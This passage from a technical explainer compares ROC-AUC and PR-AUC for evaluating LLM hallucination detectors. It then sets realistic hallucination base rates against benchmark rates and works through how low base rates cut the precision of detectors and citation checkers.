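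The low base rate widens A's lead in PR-AUC but does not cause the difference in rankings. Suppose half of the sentences were hallucinated and the detectors followed the same patterns. ROC-AUC would still be 0.75 for A and 0.90 for B, while PR-AUC would be 0.82 for A and 0.76 for B. The two measures would still rank the detectors differently, but A's lead in PR-AUC would be 0.06 instead of 0.47.

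### How each measure weights a false alarm

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, wrote both areas in terms of the false positive rate. To follow their formulas, pick a hallucinated item at random and set the threshold at its score, $t$. Let $\text{FPR}(t)$ be the share of sound items flagged at that threshold, $F(t)$ the share of all items flagged, and $\pi$ the base rate. Averaging over the hallucinated items then gives

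$$\text{ROC-AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right]$$

$$\text{PR-AUC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

In the ten-sentence list, the hallucinations are at ranks 1, 3 and 6. The false positive rates at those ranks are 0, 1/7 and 3/7. Their mean is 0.19, and subtracting it from 1 gives a ROC-AUC of 0.81. Dividing each rate by the share of the list flagged at that rank (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6) gives 0, 0.48 and 0.71, with a mean of 0.40. Multiplying this mean by 0.7, the share of sound sentences, and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.72, the average precision found earlier.

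The second formula restates average precision, because $(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(t)/F(t)$ is the share of flagged items that are sound. The two measures differ only in the constant $1-\pi$, which is the same for every detector on a dataset, and the division by $F(t)$. So PR-AUC weights false positives by the inverse of the share of items flagged, while ROC-AUC weights them all equally.

Dividing by the share of sentences flagged multiplies the false positive rate by 200 when 50 of 10,000 sentences are flagged, and by about nine when 1,090 are. Detector B has a false positive rate of 0.10 at every threshold where it catches another hallucination, which lowers its ROC-AUC by 0.10 and its PR-AUC by 0.95.

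PR-AUC also barely depends on the ranking far down the list. If A moved one of its scattered hallucinations from rank 9,000 to rank 2,000, its ROC-AUC would rise by 0.007 and its PR-AUC by about 0.0003.

McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a sound item ranked directly above a hallucinated one. Swapping the two corrects the mistake and always raises ROC-AUC by the same amount, because it fixes one pair out of all the pairs of a sound and a hallucinated item. According to their second theorem, the swap raises PR-AUC more if the mistake is higher in the list. The ten-sentence list contains two mistakes.

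| Correction | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Swap ranks 2 and 3 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Swap ranks 5 and 6 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The size of the gain can be written down exactly. If the $k$-th hallucination moves up from rank $r$ to rank $r-1$, and there are $n_H$ hallucinations, average precision rises by

$$\frac{k}{n_H\, r\,(r-1)}$$

This usually shrinks quickly as $r$ grows, but the theorem is slightly too strong in claiming that it always does. In a list of four sound sentences followed by two hallucinated ones, a sound one and a hallucinated one, correcting the mistake at ranks 4 and 5 raises average precision by 0.017, while correcting the one at ranks 7 and 8 raises it by 0.018. Exceptions like this occur only when precision rises further down the list, as it can when the highest-scoring items are mostly sound. The theorem holds for a detector whose precision falls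 steadily.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the measures should depend on which mistakes matter to the user. In their view, class imbalance is not the deciding factor.

### Does ROC-AUC mislead when hallucinations are rare?

Many researchers prefer PR-AUC when positives are rare. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) calls PR-AUC more informative for its detector because hallucinated tokens are sparse. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classification with rare positives, warns that ROC-AUC can mislead under severe imbalance. But *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses ROC-AUC because it is robust to imbalance.

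McDermott and colleagues used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that PR-AUC is better when classes are imbalanced. They found it in 424 papers. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most frequently cited paper was by Davis and Goadrich, who argued that precision-recall curves are more informative on skewed data, but not that the area under the curve is a better way to choose between models.

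Davis and Goadrich argue that ROC curves can look too optimistic because a large change in the number of false positives may barely change the false positive rate. Suppose a detector catches 60 hallucinations in the pool of 10,000 and its false alarms double from 99 to 198. The point on the ROC plot moves right by only 0.01, but precision falls from 38% to 23%, and the reviewer has 99 more sound sentences to read.

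Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued for this view in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated detectors on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one threshold, a detector caught 500 positives and flagged 16% of the negatives, which meant 160 false alarms in the balanced set and 1,600 in the imbalanced one. Precision was about 75% in the balanced set and about 25% in the imbalanced one, but the ROC curve was the same for both.

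They also simulated two detectors with the same ROC-AUC but different early retrieval, which is how well a detector does on the outputs it scores highest. The last two rows below follow from the score distributions they used.

| | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 32% | 4% |
| False positive rate at 95% recall | 81% | 53% |

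PR-AUC ranks the detector with good early retrieval higher on both balanced and imbalanced data, but the other detector is better for someone who needs 95% recall.

ROC-AUC and PR-AUC ranked two programs in opposite order when Saito and Rehmsmeier retested software that searches genomes for microRNA genes, which encode short regulatory molecules. One of their test sets had 111 genes among 13,555 candidates, a base rate of 0.8%. RNAmicro had a ROC-AUC of 0.886 and a PR-AUC of 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower ROC-AUC, 0.772, but a higher PR-AUC, 0.106. At one threshold, MiRFinder found about a quarter of the genes, and about a quarter of the candidates it flagged were genes. The precision of the other programs was close to chance. A biologist who planned to test only the top candidates would have picked the wrong program by using ROC-AUC.

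Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, dispute what such results mean. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 items at positive-to-negative ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's ROC-AUC stayed constant, as did the ranking of the three, but PR-AUC changed drastically with the ratio.

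They argue that imbalance doesn't inflate ROC-AUC because it doesn't affect ROC-AUC at all. In their example, the same point on a ROC curve corresponds to a precision of 0.87 at a positive-to-negative ratio of 1:9 and 0.39 at 1:99. Anyone who knows the base rate can calculate these values from the curve, so the curve doesn't hide the poor precision. A reader who doesn't do the calculation may still miss it, which was much of Saito and Rehmsmeier's complaint.

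Richardson and colleagues accept that the full ROC-AUC can't separate detectors with good and poor early retrieval. They propose using partial ROC-AUC, which can separate them and stays constant across base rates. They tested it on two methods for predicting which parts of an antibody bind to its target. The better method led by 0.02 in ROC-AUC, 0.09 in PR-AUC and 0.07 in partial ROC-AUC up to a false positive rate of 0.1. ROC-AUC didn't change when they equalised the numbers of positives and negatives, so imbalance did not cause the small gap in ROC-AUC.

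ROC-AUC stays constant when negatives are added only if the new negatives are as hard to tell from positives as the existing ones. When Richardson and colleagues added only very low-scoring negatives to the antibody data, ROC-AUC rose and PR-AUC stayed the same. The ten-sentence list shows both effects.

| Change to the ten-sentence list | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Add 63 sound sentences with the same spread of scores as the original seven | 0.81 | 0.42 |
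| Add 63 sound sentences that all rank last | 0.98 | 0.72 |

This matters for detectors that judge small units, because a response contains many words that no reasonable detector would flag. *HalluEntity* (2025), a benchmark that labels hallucinations at the entity level, favors PR-AUC because the true negatives often include uninformative items such as prepositions and conjunctions. That is a better argument for PR-AUC than rarity alone, since easy negatives raise ROC-AUC without making the detector more useful.

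### Can PR-AUC be corrected for the base rate?

Richardson and colleagues tried three ways to remove PR-AUC's dependence on the base rate: subtracting the base rate, dividing by it, and rescaling the area so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. None of these made the score constant, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of the detector's curve.

The table shows how detectors A and B would perform in a large pool as the base rate falls, if each kept its pattern. ROC-AUC stays at 0.75 for A and 0.90 for B.

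| Detector and score | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, PR-AUC | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| A, minus base rate | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| A, divided by base rate | 1.6 | 6.0 | 52 |
| A, rescaled | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| B, PR-AUC | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| B, minus base rate | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| B, divided by base rate | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| B, rescaled | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

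Subtraction makes A appear to improve and B appear to get worse as hallucinations become rarer, although neither detector has changed. Division makes both appear to improve, A by a factor of more than 30 and B by a factor of three.

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, still divide PR-AUC by each model's error rate to compare detectors across models. They interpret the result as the detector's advantage over random guessing. Their detectors are linear probes trained to find faulty tool calls (tool calls are requests a language model sends to outside software). The positive class includes wrong values and syntax errors as well as invented tool names, so it is broader than hallucination.

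A perfect detector has a PR-AUC of 1, so the highest possible normalized score is 1 divided by the error rate. The models that Yeats and colleagues kept for the analysis had error rates from 8.8% to 16.4%, so a perfect detector would score 11.4 on the most accurate model and 6.1 on the least accurate.

Yeats and colleagues report that probes on models with 70 billion parameters scored about 2 higher, on average, than probes on models with about 8 billion. But the larger models also made fewer errors, which raised their average maximum possible score to 9.2, against 6.9 for the smaller models. Part of the advantage may therefore come from dividing by a lower error rate. Probes on the larger models also led by about 0.06 in ROC-AUC, their main measure, so the conclusion that probes work better on larger models doesn't depend on the divided score.

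When several detectors are tested on the same outputs, dividing their scores by the base rate doesn't change their ranking, because every score is divided by the same number.

Flach and Kull propose a more thorough repair. They object that PR-AUC averages precision values arithmetically, while F1 uses a harmonic mean. They also object that chance performance moves with the base rate. Their solution replaces precision and recall with "gains":

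$$\text{precision gain} = \frac{\text{precision} - \pi}{(1-\pi)\,\text{precision}} \qquad \text{recall gain} = \frac{\text{recall} - \pi}{(1-\pi)\,\text{recall}}$$

Precision gain and recall gain are each 0 when the original value equals the base rate and 1 when it is perfect. A detector that flags everything has a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1 at any base rate. Points on a plot of the two gains can be joined by straight lines, and the area under the curve is related to an average, over many thresholds, of F1 rescaled in a similar way.

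Using the gain curve instead of PR-AUC can change which model scores higher. On the white-clover dataset, logistic regression has a higher PR-AUC than AdaBoost (0.773 against 0.724), but AdaBoost has the larger area under the gain curve (0.714 against 0.687). The order changes because AdaBoost does badly at the very top of the list, and the gain curve leaves out the part where recall is below the base rate.

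At low base rates, however, very low recall values take up most of the gain curve's horizontal axis. With 1% of sentences hallucinated, a recall of 10% already has a recall gain of 0.91, and a recall of 50% has a gain of 0.99, so recall between 1% and 10% takes up about nine-tenths of the axis. On the running example, detector A's area is about 0.99 and B's is 0.04. Someone who needs to catch most hallucinations would learn very little from these numbers. Richardson and colleagues observe that few people have adopted such corrections.

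### Pools that mix different base rates

McDermott and colleagues argue that PR-AUC is unfair when a test set contains groups of items with different base rates. Their third theorem assumes two groups and a model whose scores are perfectly calibrated in one of them, so that, for example, 30% of the items scored 0.3 are positive. As the base rate in that group approaches zero, the single correction that would most improve PR-AUC almost certainly involves two items from the other group. This happens because items from the low-rate group mostly have low scores, and PR-AUC gives little weight to mistakes among low-scoring items.

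They tested this with two simulated groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. In one experiment, a program repeatedly corrected whichever mistake would most improve the chosen measure. When the measure was PR-AUC, the 5% group improved much more. When it was ROC-AUC, the two groups improved about equally.

In a more realistic experiment, the program chose the best of 15 small random reshufflings at each step. Optimising PR-AUC then made the ranking within the 1% group worse. Each group had only 200 items in the first experiment and 100 in the second, so the 1% group would have had about two positives in the first and one in the second. McDermott and colleagues repeated the experiments on 20 simulated datasets, but the conditions are still extreme.

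The results on real data were milder. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four datasets common in fairness research and compared groups defined by sex and race. Choosing models by PR-AUC tended to favor the group with the higher base rate when the groups' rates differed more, but the results were mixed when the rates were similar. The size of this effect correlated strongly with the difference in base rates (0.905), though across only four datasets and two attributes.

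None of these experiments involved hallucinations, but it is reasonable to infer that the same could happen across topics. Suppose a test set mixes questions about obscure people, where a model often hallucinates, with questions about drug doses, where it seldom does. A developer who chose a detector by its PR-AUC on the whole set might get one that works well on obscure people and poorly on doses.

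ROC-AUC has a different weakness on a mixed pool, because it can reward a detector for recognising an item's topic. Suppose half of the items come from a topic with a 5% hallucination rate and half from one with a 1% rate. A detector that gave every item in the first topic the same score, and every item in the second the same lower score, would get a ROC-AUC of 0.67 but do no better than chance within each topic. Scoring each topic separately would reveal both problems.

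### Which measure fits which use

McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC-AUC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, for uses where a miss has serious consequences, and for sharing scarce resources fairly between groups. They recommend PR-AUC where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups isn't a concern, such as when choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. Detectors A and B fit this advice, since A is better for producing a short list and B for catching every hallucination.

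Their case for ROC-AUC as the neutral choice is weaker. They argue that if nobody knows how a model will be used, every mistake should count equally. But equal weights also imply something about use. Flach and Kull cite a result that connects ROC-AUC with accuracy, averaged over users who flag anywhere from none to all of the items, with every share equally likely:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] = \pi(1-\pi)(2\,\text{ROC-AUC} - 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

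In the running example, the average user would flag 5,000 of the 10,000 sentences to find 100 hallucinations, which hardly anyone would do. These imaginary users have an expected accuracy of 50.5% with A and 50.8% with B, so B's large lead in ROC-AUC improves their accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

Rarity also matters more in practice than McDermott and colleagues suggest. Suppose a team is willing to read two sentences for every hallucination in the pool. If about 10,000 sentences include 100 hallucinations, the team reads 200, so its false positive rate can't go above about 2%. If half of the pool were hallucinated, the team could read everything. As hallucinations become rarer, the part of the ROC curve that the team can use shrinks toward the left edge, and more of the full ROC-AUC comes from thresholds the team will never set. The common advice to use PR-AUC for rare positives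 is therefore often sensible, even though the usual explanation, that imbalance inflates ROC-AUC, is wrong.

ROC-AUC is safer for comparing results across datasets with different hallucination rates, as long as the sound items are about equally hard in each. PR-AUC is more useful for comparing detectors on one dataset when the base rate is realistic and people will read only the top-ranked items.

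If the two measures disagree on the same dataset, the detectors' curves cross, and the better detector depends on how much text the user will check. The curves for A and B cross at about 1,045 sentences, so A is the better choice for a team that plans to read fewer, despite its lower ROC-AUC. B is better for a team that plans to read more.

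## How rare are hallucinations in use, compared with the test sets?

PR-AUC depends on the base rate, so a test-set score indicates how well a detector will perform in use only if hallucinations are about as common in the test set as in the text it will check. They are usually much more common in the test set. For recent models, measured rates in ordinary use range from under 1% of claims to about 12% of answers, while in many test sets roughly half or more of the items are hallucinated.

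### Clinical notes checked by doctors

One of the most careful counts comes from medicine. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn transcripts of mock primary care consultations into clinical notes. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts, which produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors, from a pool of 50, compared each sentence with the transcript and labeled it a hallucination if they found no evidence for it there. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

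The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences, or 1.47%. They rated 84 of these as major (0.65% of all sentences), meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The running example, with 100 hallucinations in 10,000 sentences, is therefore fairly realistic for this kind of text. At the rate in the clinical notes, those 10,000 sentences would contain 147 hallucinations, 65 of them major.

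The notes also left out 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences that they should or could have covered (3.45%). A hallucination detector can't detect omissions because there is no generated text to score.

The hallucination rate averaged 1.47% but varied widely between prompts. With one structured prompt, the 25 notes contained nine hallucinations. In another experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Those 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, 25 of them major. That experiment, one of 18, produced 28% of all the hallucinations in the study. Without it, the overall rate would be about 1.1%, assuming its notes were of average length.

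Asgari and colleagues rejected the fact-extraction step because it caused so many errors. A finished product would presumably use one of the better prompts and have a rate below 1.47%. But real consultations may be messier than mock ones, which could raise the rate. The base rate depends on the model, prompt and task, so a developer who changes the prompt may need to measure it again.

### Answers in ChatGPT

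OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document about the model's testing published with the model, gives error rates for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access picked out the factual claims in each response and looked for errors. The rates in the table come from the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. All four models could search the web.

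| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The claim rate for gpt-5-thinking is almost the same as its response rate, even though each response contains seven or eight claims. This is because the claim rate includes minor errors, while the response rate counts only major ones. If errors of both kinds fell on claims independently, about 29% of this model's responses would contain at least one error. So most of its errors must be minor, or concentrated in a few responses, or both.

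These rates are approximate. When people independently checked the same claims, they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Even so, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the rate being measured, which is one claim in 22.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (December 2025), 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers to ChatGPT queries had errors with search and 12.0% without it. The previous model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, had errors in 8.8% and 12.7%. OpenAI ran both at the maximum reasoning effort, so users with ordinary settings may see more errors.

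The hallucination rate per claim is much lower in use than in the test sets. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five areas, including law, tax and current events. Aigazine, a news site, reports that overall, according to the same card, 0.8% of claims were wrong and 5.8% of responses had a major error.

Aigazine also lists GPT-5 Thinking at 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. In August, OpenAI had reported 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses for gpt-5-thinking. If Aigazine copied the figures correctly, the claim rate fell by three quarters between the two cards while the response rate rose by half, for nominally the same model. The prompts, the grader or the version of the model must have changed. Rates from different cards are therefore poor evidence of a trend, and comparisons within one card are safer.

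The GPT-5.2 figures are a year old and hard to update, because OpenAI's main hallucination tests for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra used conversations in which users had reported a factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such conversations should be much higher than in production.

### How the unit changes the rate

The clinical notes averaged 29 sentences each. If every sentence has probability $p$ of being hallucinated, independently of the others, the probability that a note of $n$ sentences contains at least one hallucination is

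$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.0147 and $n$ = 29, this is 35%. For major hallucinations alone, it is 17%. The same text can therefore have a base rate of one in 68 or about one in three, depending on whether we count sentences or notes. A doctor signs a whole note, so the rate per note is closer to what matters for the doctor, but the rate per sentence is the one that applies to a detector that scores sentences.

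The 35% estimate assumes that errors were independent, which they probably were not. They clustered by prompt, and treating the fact-extraction experiment separately from the other 17 lowers the estimate to 31%. Errors may also cluster within a note, because a model that invents a diagnosis in one section is likely to invent a treatment for it in the next, and because some consultations are harder to summarize than others. If so, fewer notes contain a hallucination, but the affected notes contain more of them.

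Citations show the same effect on a larger scale. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, audited 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference and found fabricated citations in 53 of them, or 1.1%. The rate per reference must be far lower, because every paper has many references and a single fabricated one is enough for the paper to count. If the papers averaged 50 references and each of the 53 had two fabricated ones, 106 of about 242,000 references would be fabricated, or 0.04%.

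A tool that checks references one by one would encounter roughly that lower rate. But the audit doesn't show how often language models invent references, because it covered papers whose authors may not have used a model for their references. Its count also leaves out any fabrications it missed.

How much a new model appears to improve can depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. On conversations that users had flagged for errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error. GPT-5.5 made more claims per response, so each response had more chances to include an error.

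Suppose a model makes ten claims per response and gets 10% of them wrong. If errors are independent, 65% of its responses will contain an error. If its successor gets only 7.7% of claims wrong but makes 12 or 13 claims per response, about 63% of its responses will still contain one. Whether that is much of an improvement depends on whether the user wanted the extra claims.

### Rates that leave out correct answers

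Some published hallucination rates exclude correct answers from the denominator. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which models may decline to answer. The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including refusals. A model that answered 95 questions out of 100 correctly and got the other five wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%, because none of those five responses was a refusal.

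This is a sensible way to measure whether a model admits ignorance, but it doesn't give a base rate for a detector. The results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI used to test its models without web access, show how much the possible rates can differ. OpenAI reports the shares of questions that the model answered correctly and wrongly, and the model didn't answer the rest. The last three columns are calculated from those shares.

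| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not answered | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers attempted | Wrong, of responses not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

The smaller GPT-5 model looks better than the larger one when errors are counted as a share of all questions, because it declined more than half of them. It looks worse when errors are counted as a share of attempted answers, and much better by AA-Omniscience's method. For a detector that checks only the answers a model gives, the relevant base rate is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Using the 89% for gpt-5-thinking as that base rate would overstate it by a factor of two.

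### Why test sets contain so many hallucinations

In the endoscopy benchmark described earlier, between 44% and 76% of the answers were hallucinated, depending on the model. In WikiBio, the set of GPT-3 biographies, 73% of the sentences contained errors. That is fifty times the per-sentence rate in the clinical notes, though the definitions differ.

One reason is that researchers choose hard questions. A model's error rate can vary widely with the material. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong. On FActScore, a benchmark of biographies of notable people, 3.7% of its claims were wrong without web access, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, and 1.0% were wrong with it, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. But benchmarks aren't always harder than real use. On ChatGPT prompts, 4.5% of the model's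 claims were wrong with web access, a higher rate than on the biographies, although OpenAI used a different grading procedure for each.

Developers also choose hard cases to see differences between models. If a model makes an error in only a few percent of ordinary answers, most ordinary prompts won't help show whether its successor is better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI intends these sets to give "a sensitive research signal over time" and states that the resulting rates don't reflect how common errors are in production.

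Testing a new model on an older model's failures can also make the new model look better than it is. Zvi points out in *GPT 5.5* that the older model did badly in the conversations users flagged, which should give any new model a small edge. Some of the older model's errors happened by chance and might not recur even if it answered again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) separately measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the particular error the user reported.

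A weak generator also raises the base rate. WikiBio's biographies come from GPT-3, released in 2020, and many later studies use small open models because their detectors need to read the model's internal activations. In OpenAI's comparison of seven models much newer than GPT-3, the share of wrong claims on the FActScore biographies without web access ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%.

Other test sets have a high base rate because of how researchers build them. They may write errors into sound text. If they make one corrupted copy of each passage and keep the original, half of the passages are hallucinated. Or they may balance the classes by discarding sound items. In the running example, keeping all 100 hallucinated sentences and a random 100 of the 9,900 sound ones raises the base rate from 1% to 50%.

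A test of whether a detector can locate errors exactly may include only responses already known to be wrong. Suppose the 10,000 sentences come from 1,000 responses of ten sentences each, and the 100 hallucinations are all in different responses. Dropping the 900 correct responses leaves 1,000 sentences, of which 10% are hallucinated. The detector is then never tested on an entirely correct response, though most responses in use would be entirely correct.

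Test sets contain a higher share of hallucinations largely because finding them at their natural rate takes so much checking. At the rate in the clinical notes, doctors have to check about 6,800 sentences to find 100 hallucinations, compared with 200 sentences in a balanced set. A random sample of 500 sentences would contain about seven hallucinations, too few to tell whether a detector's recall is 60% or 80%.

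Measuring rarer errors requires checking many more replies. OpenAI regenerated the last reply in roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to estimate how often its models misbehave. In a sample of that size, a single case corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, and a behavior must occur at a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Checking that many replies by hand would be too expensive, so OpenAI used a language model as the judge.

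Deployment simulation, which regenerates replies in ordinary conversations, is a promising alternative to collecting hard cases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this method predicted the rates seen in production better than traditional evaluations did. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used it to have the new model answer past ChatGPT conversations, and described the rate of fabricated facts as very low. OpenAI also noted that the judge for this category has relatively low precision, so some of the cases the judge counted were probably false alarms.

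Some ways of enriching a test set with hallucinations distort a detector's scores more than others. Randomly discarding items without hallucinations changes only the base rate, so a user who knows the base rate in use can still calculate the expected precision. Hard questions, weak generators and injected errors change the items themselves, and no formula can correct for that. For example, a drug dose that a researcher made up and inserted into a note may be easier or harder to detect than one a current model would invent.

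## What happens to precision when hallucinations are rare?

Anyone who knows a detector's recall and false positive rate can work out its precision at any base rate. Suppose a pool has $N$ units and a base rate of $\pi$. It contains $\pi N$ hallucinated units, and a detector with recall $R$ flags $R\pi N$ of them. The other $(1-\pi)N$ units are sound, and with a false positive rate of $F$ the detector flags $F(1-\pi)N$ of those. Precision is the hallucinated share of all the flags. The $N$ cancels, which leaves

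$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

This is a case of Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given a hallucination into the probability of a hallucination given a flag. The table applies it to pools of 10,000 sentences, using the running example's detector, which has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05.

| Base rate | Hallucinated sentences flagged | Sound sentences flagged | Precision |
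|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

As the base rate falls from 50% in the top row to 0.1% in the bottom row, the hits fall from 4,000 to 8, while the false alarms only double. A reviewer goes from finding 16 hallucinations for every false alarm to finding 62 false alarms for every hallucination.

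The formula is simpler when written with odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{R}{F}$$

Here $R/F$ is 16. At a base rate of 1%, the odds that a random sentence is hallucinated are 1 to 99. If the detector flags the sentence, the odds rise to 16 to 99. The base-rate odds are the same for every detector in a pool, so the detector with the higher $R/F$ has the higher precision at any base rate.

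Solving for $F$ gives the highest false positive rate that a user can accept for a target precision $P$:

$$F = R\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$$

At a base rate of 1%, a detector with a recall of 0.80 needs a false positive rate of at most 0.8% for half of its flags to be correct. For 90% of its flags to be correct, the rate must be below 0.1%. Higher recall raises these limits only slightly. Even if the detector caught every hallucination, it could flag at most 1.0% of the sentences without hallucinations and still have half of its flags correct.

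For the same reason, lowering the false positive rate usually improves precision more than raising recall does. If the detector in the example caught all 100 hallucinations instead of 80, its precision would rise from 14% to 17%. If it instead halved its false positive rate to 2.5%, its precision would rise to 24%.

### Citation checkers

Some scientific conferences now screen submissions for invented references. One of them, ICLR, used an automated checker in 2026 and reported a significant false positive rate. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test which checkers are good enough for this job. It contains 2,526 references, each with separate fields such as title, authors and venue.

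Most of the valid references come from a computer science bibliography and describe papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues made most of the hallucinated references by altering fields of real ones. They also asked language models to invent plausible references, wrote some to evade particular checks, and collected 108 from published papers. There are 14 types of error, from a DOI (a permanent identifier for a paper) that leads nowhere to a title with one or two wrong words.

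The main comparison tests thirteen tools on 1,119 of the references, 54% of them hallucinated. One tool is a simple program that looks up the DOI, and the other twelve are language models that judge each reference from memory. Kim and colleagues then used the precision formula to estimate each tool's precision if 2% of references were hallucinated. The table shows six of the tools.

| Tool | Recall | False positive rate | F1 on the benchmark | Precision at a 2% base rate |
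|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 0.627 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 0.890 | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.161 | 0.893 | 10.4% |
| DOI lookup | 0.218 | 0.043 | 0.347 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 0.766 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 0.727 | 2.6% |

GPT-5.1 has a respectable F1 of 0.77, but at a 2% base rate, 24 of every 25 references it flags would be sound. In a paper whose 50 references are all sound, it would flag about 20, Opus 4.7 about eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro two or three.

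On the benchmark, where more than half of the references are hallucinated, Opus 4.7 has a much higher F1 than Gemini 2.5 Pro but lower precision, about 87% against 92%. Opus's much higher recall outweighs the difference in precision. Gemini has the higher precision at any base rate, because its $R/F$ is 9.5 and Opus's is 5.9. At a base rate of 2%, precision is low for both models and has a larger effect on F1. Gemini's F1 would then be 0.24 and Opus's 0.19, so the ranking by F1 depends on the base rate.

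Opus may still be the better choice despite Gemini's higher precision. Among 10,000 references, 200 of them hallucinated, Gemini would find 95 of the hallucinations and raise 490 false alarms, while Opus would find 181 and raise about 1,510. Opus raises about 12 more false alarms for each additional hallucination it finds, which a conference might accept if checking a reference takes a minute.

The ranking of the two models is also unstable. The Opus figures come from September 2026 and the Gemini figures from May. Kim and colleagues had also tested Opus in May, with the same prompt and settings, and it caught 75% of the hallucinated references and wrongly flagged 7.2% of the valid ones. That gives a precision of 17.6% at a 2% base rate, slightly higher than Gemini's. The company had evidently changed its service without changing the model's name. In a smaller test with four models, rewording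 the prompt changed a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

The 2% base rate may also be too high. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for it is loose, because audits mostly count affected papers rather than references. At the rough rate of 0.04% per reference estimated earlier for accepted NeurIPS papers, Gemini's precision would be about 0.4%, or one real hallucination in roughly 260 flags.

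### Adding a second stage

Letting a language model look up references can raise recall without improving precision. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to their program bibtex-updater, which looks references up in bibliographic databases and compares the fields, and let the model decide when to use it. Recall rose from 84% to 98%, but the false positive rate also rose, from 41% to 47%, so precision at a 2% base rate stayed at about 4%.

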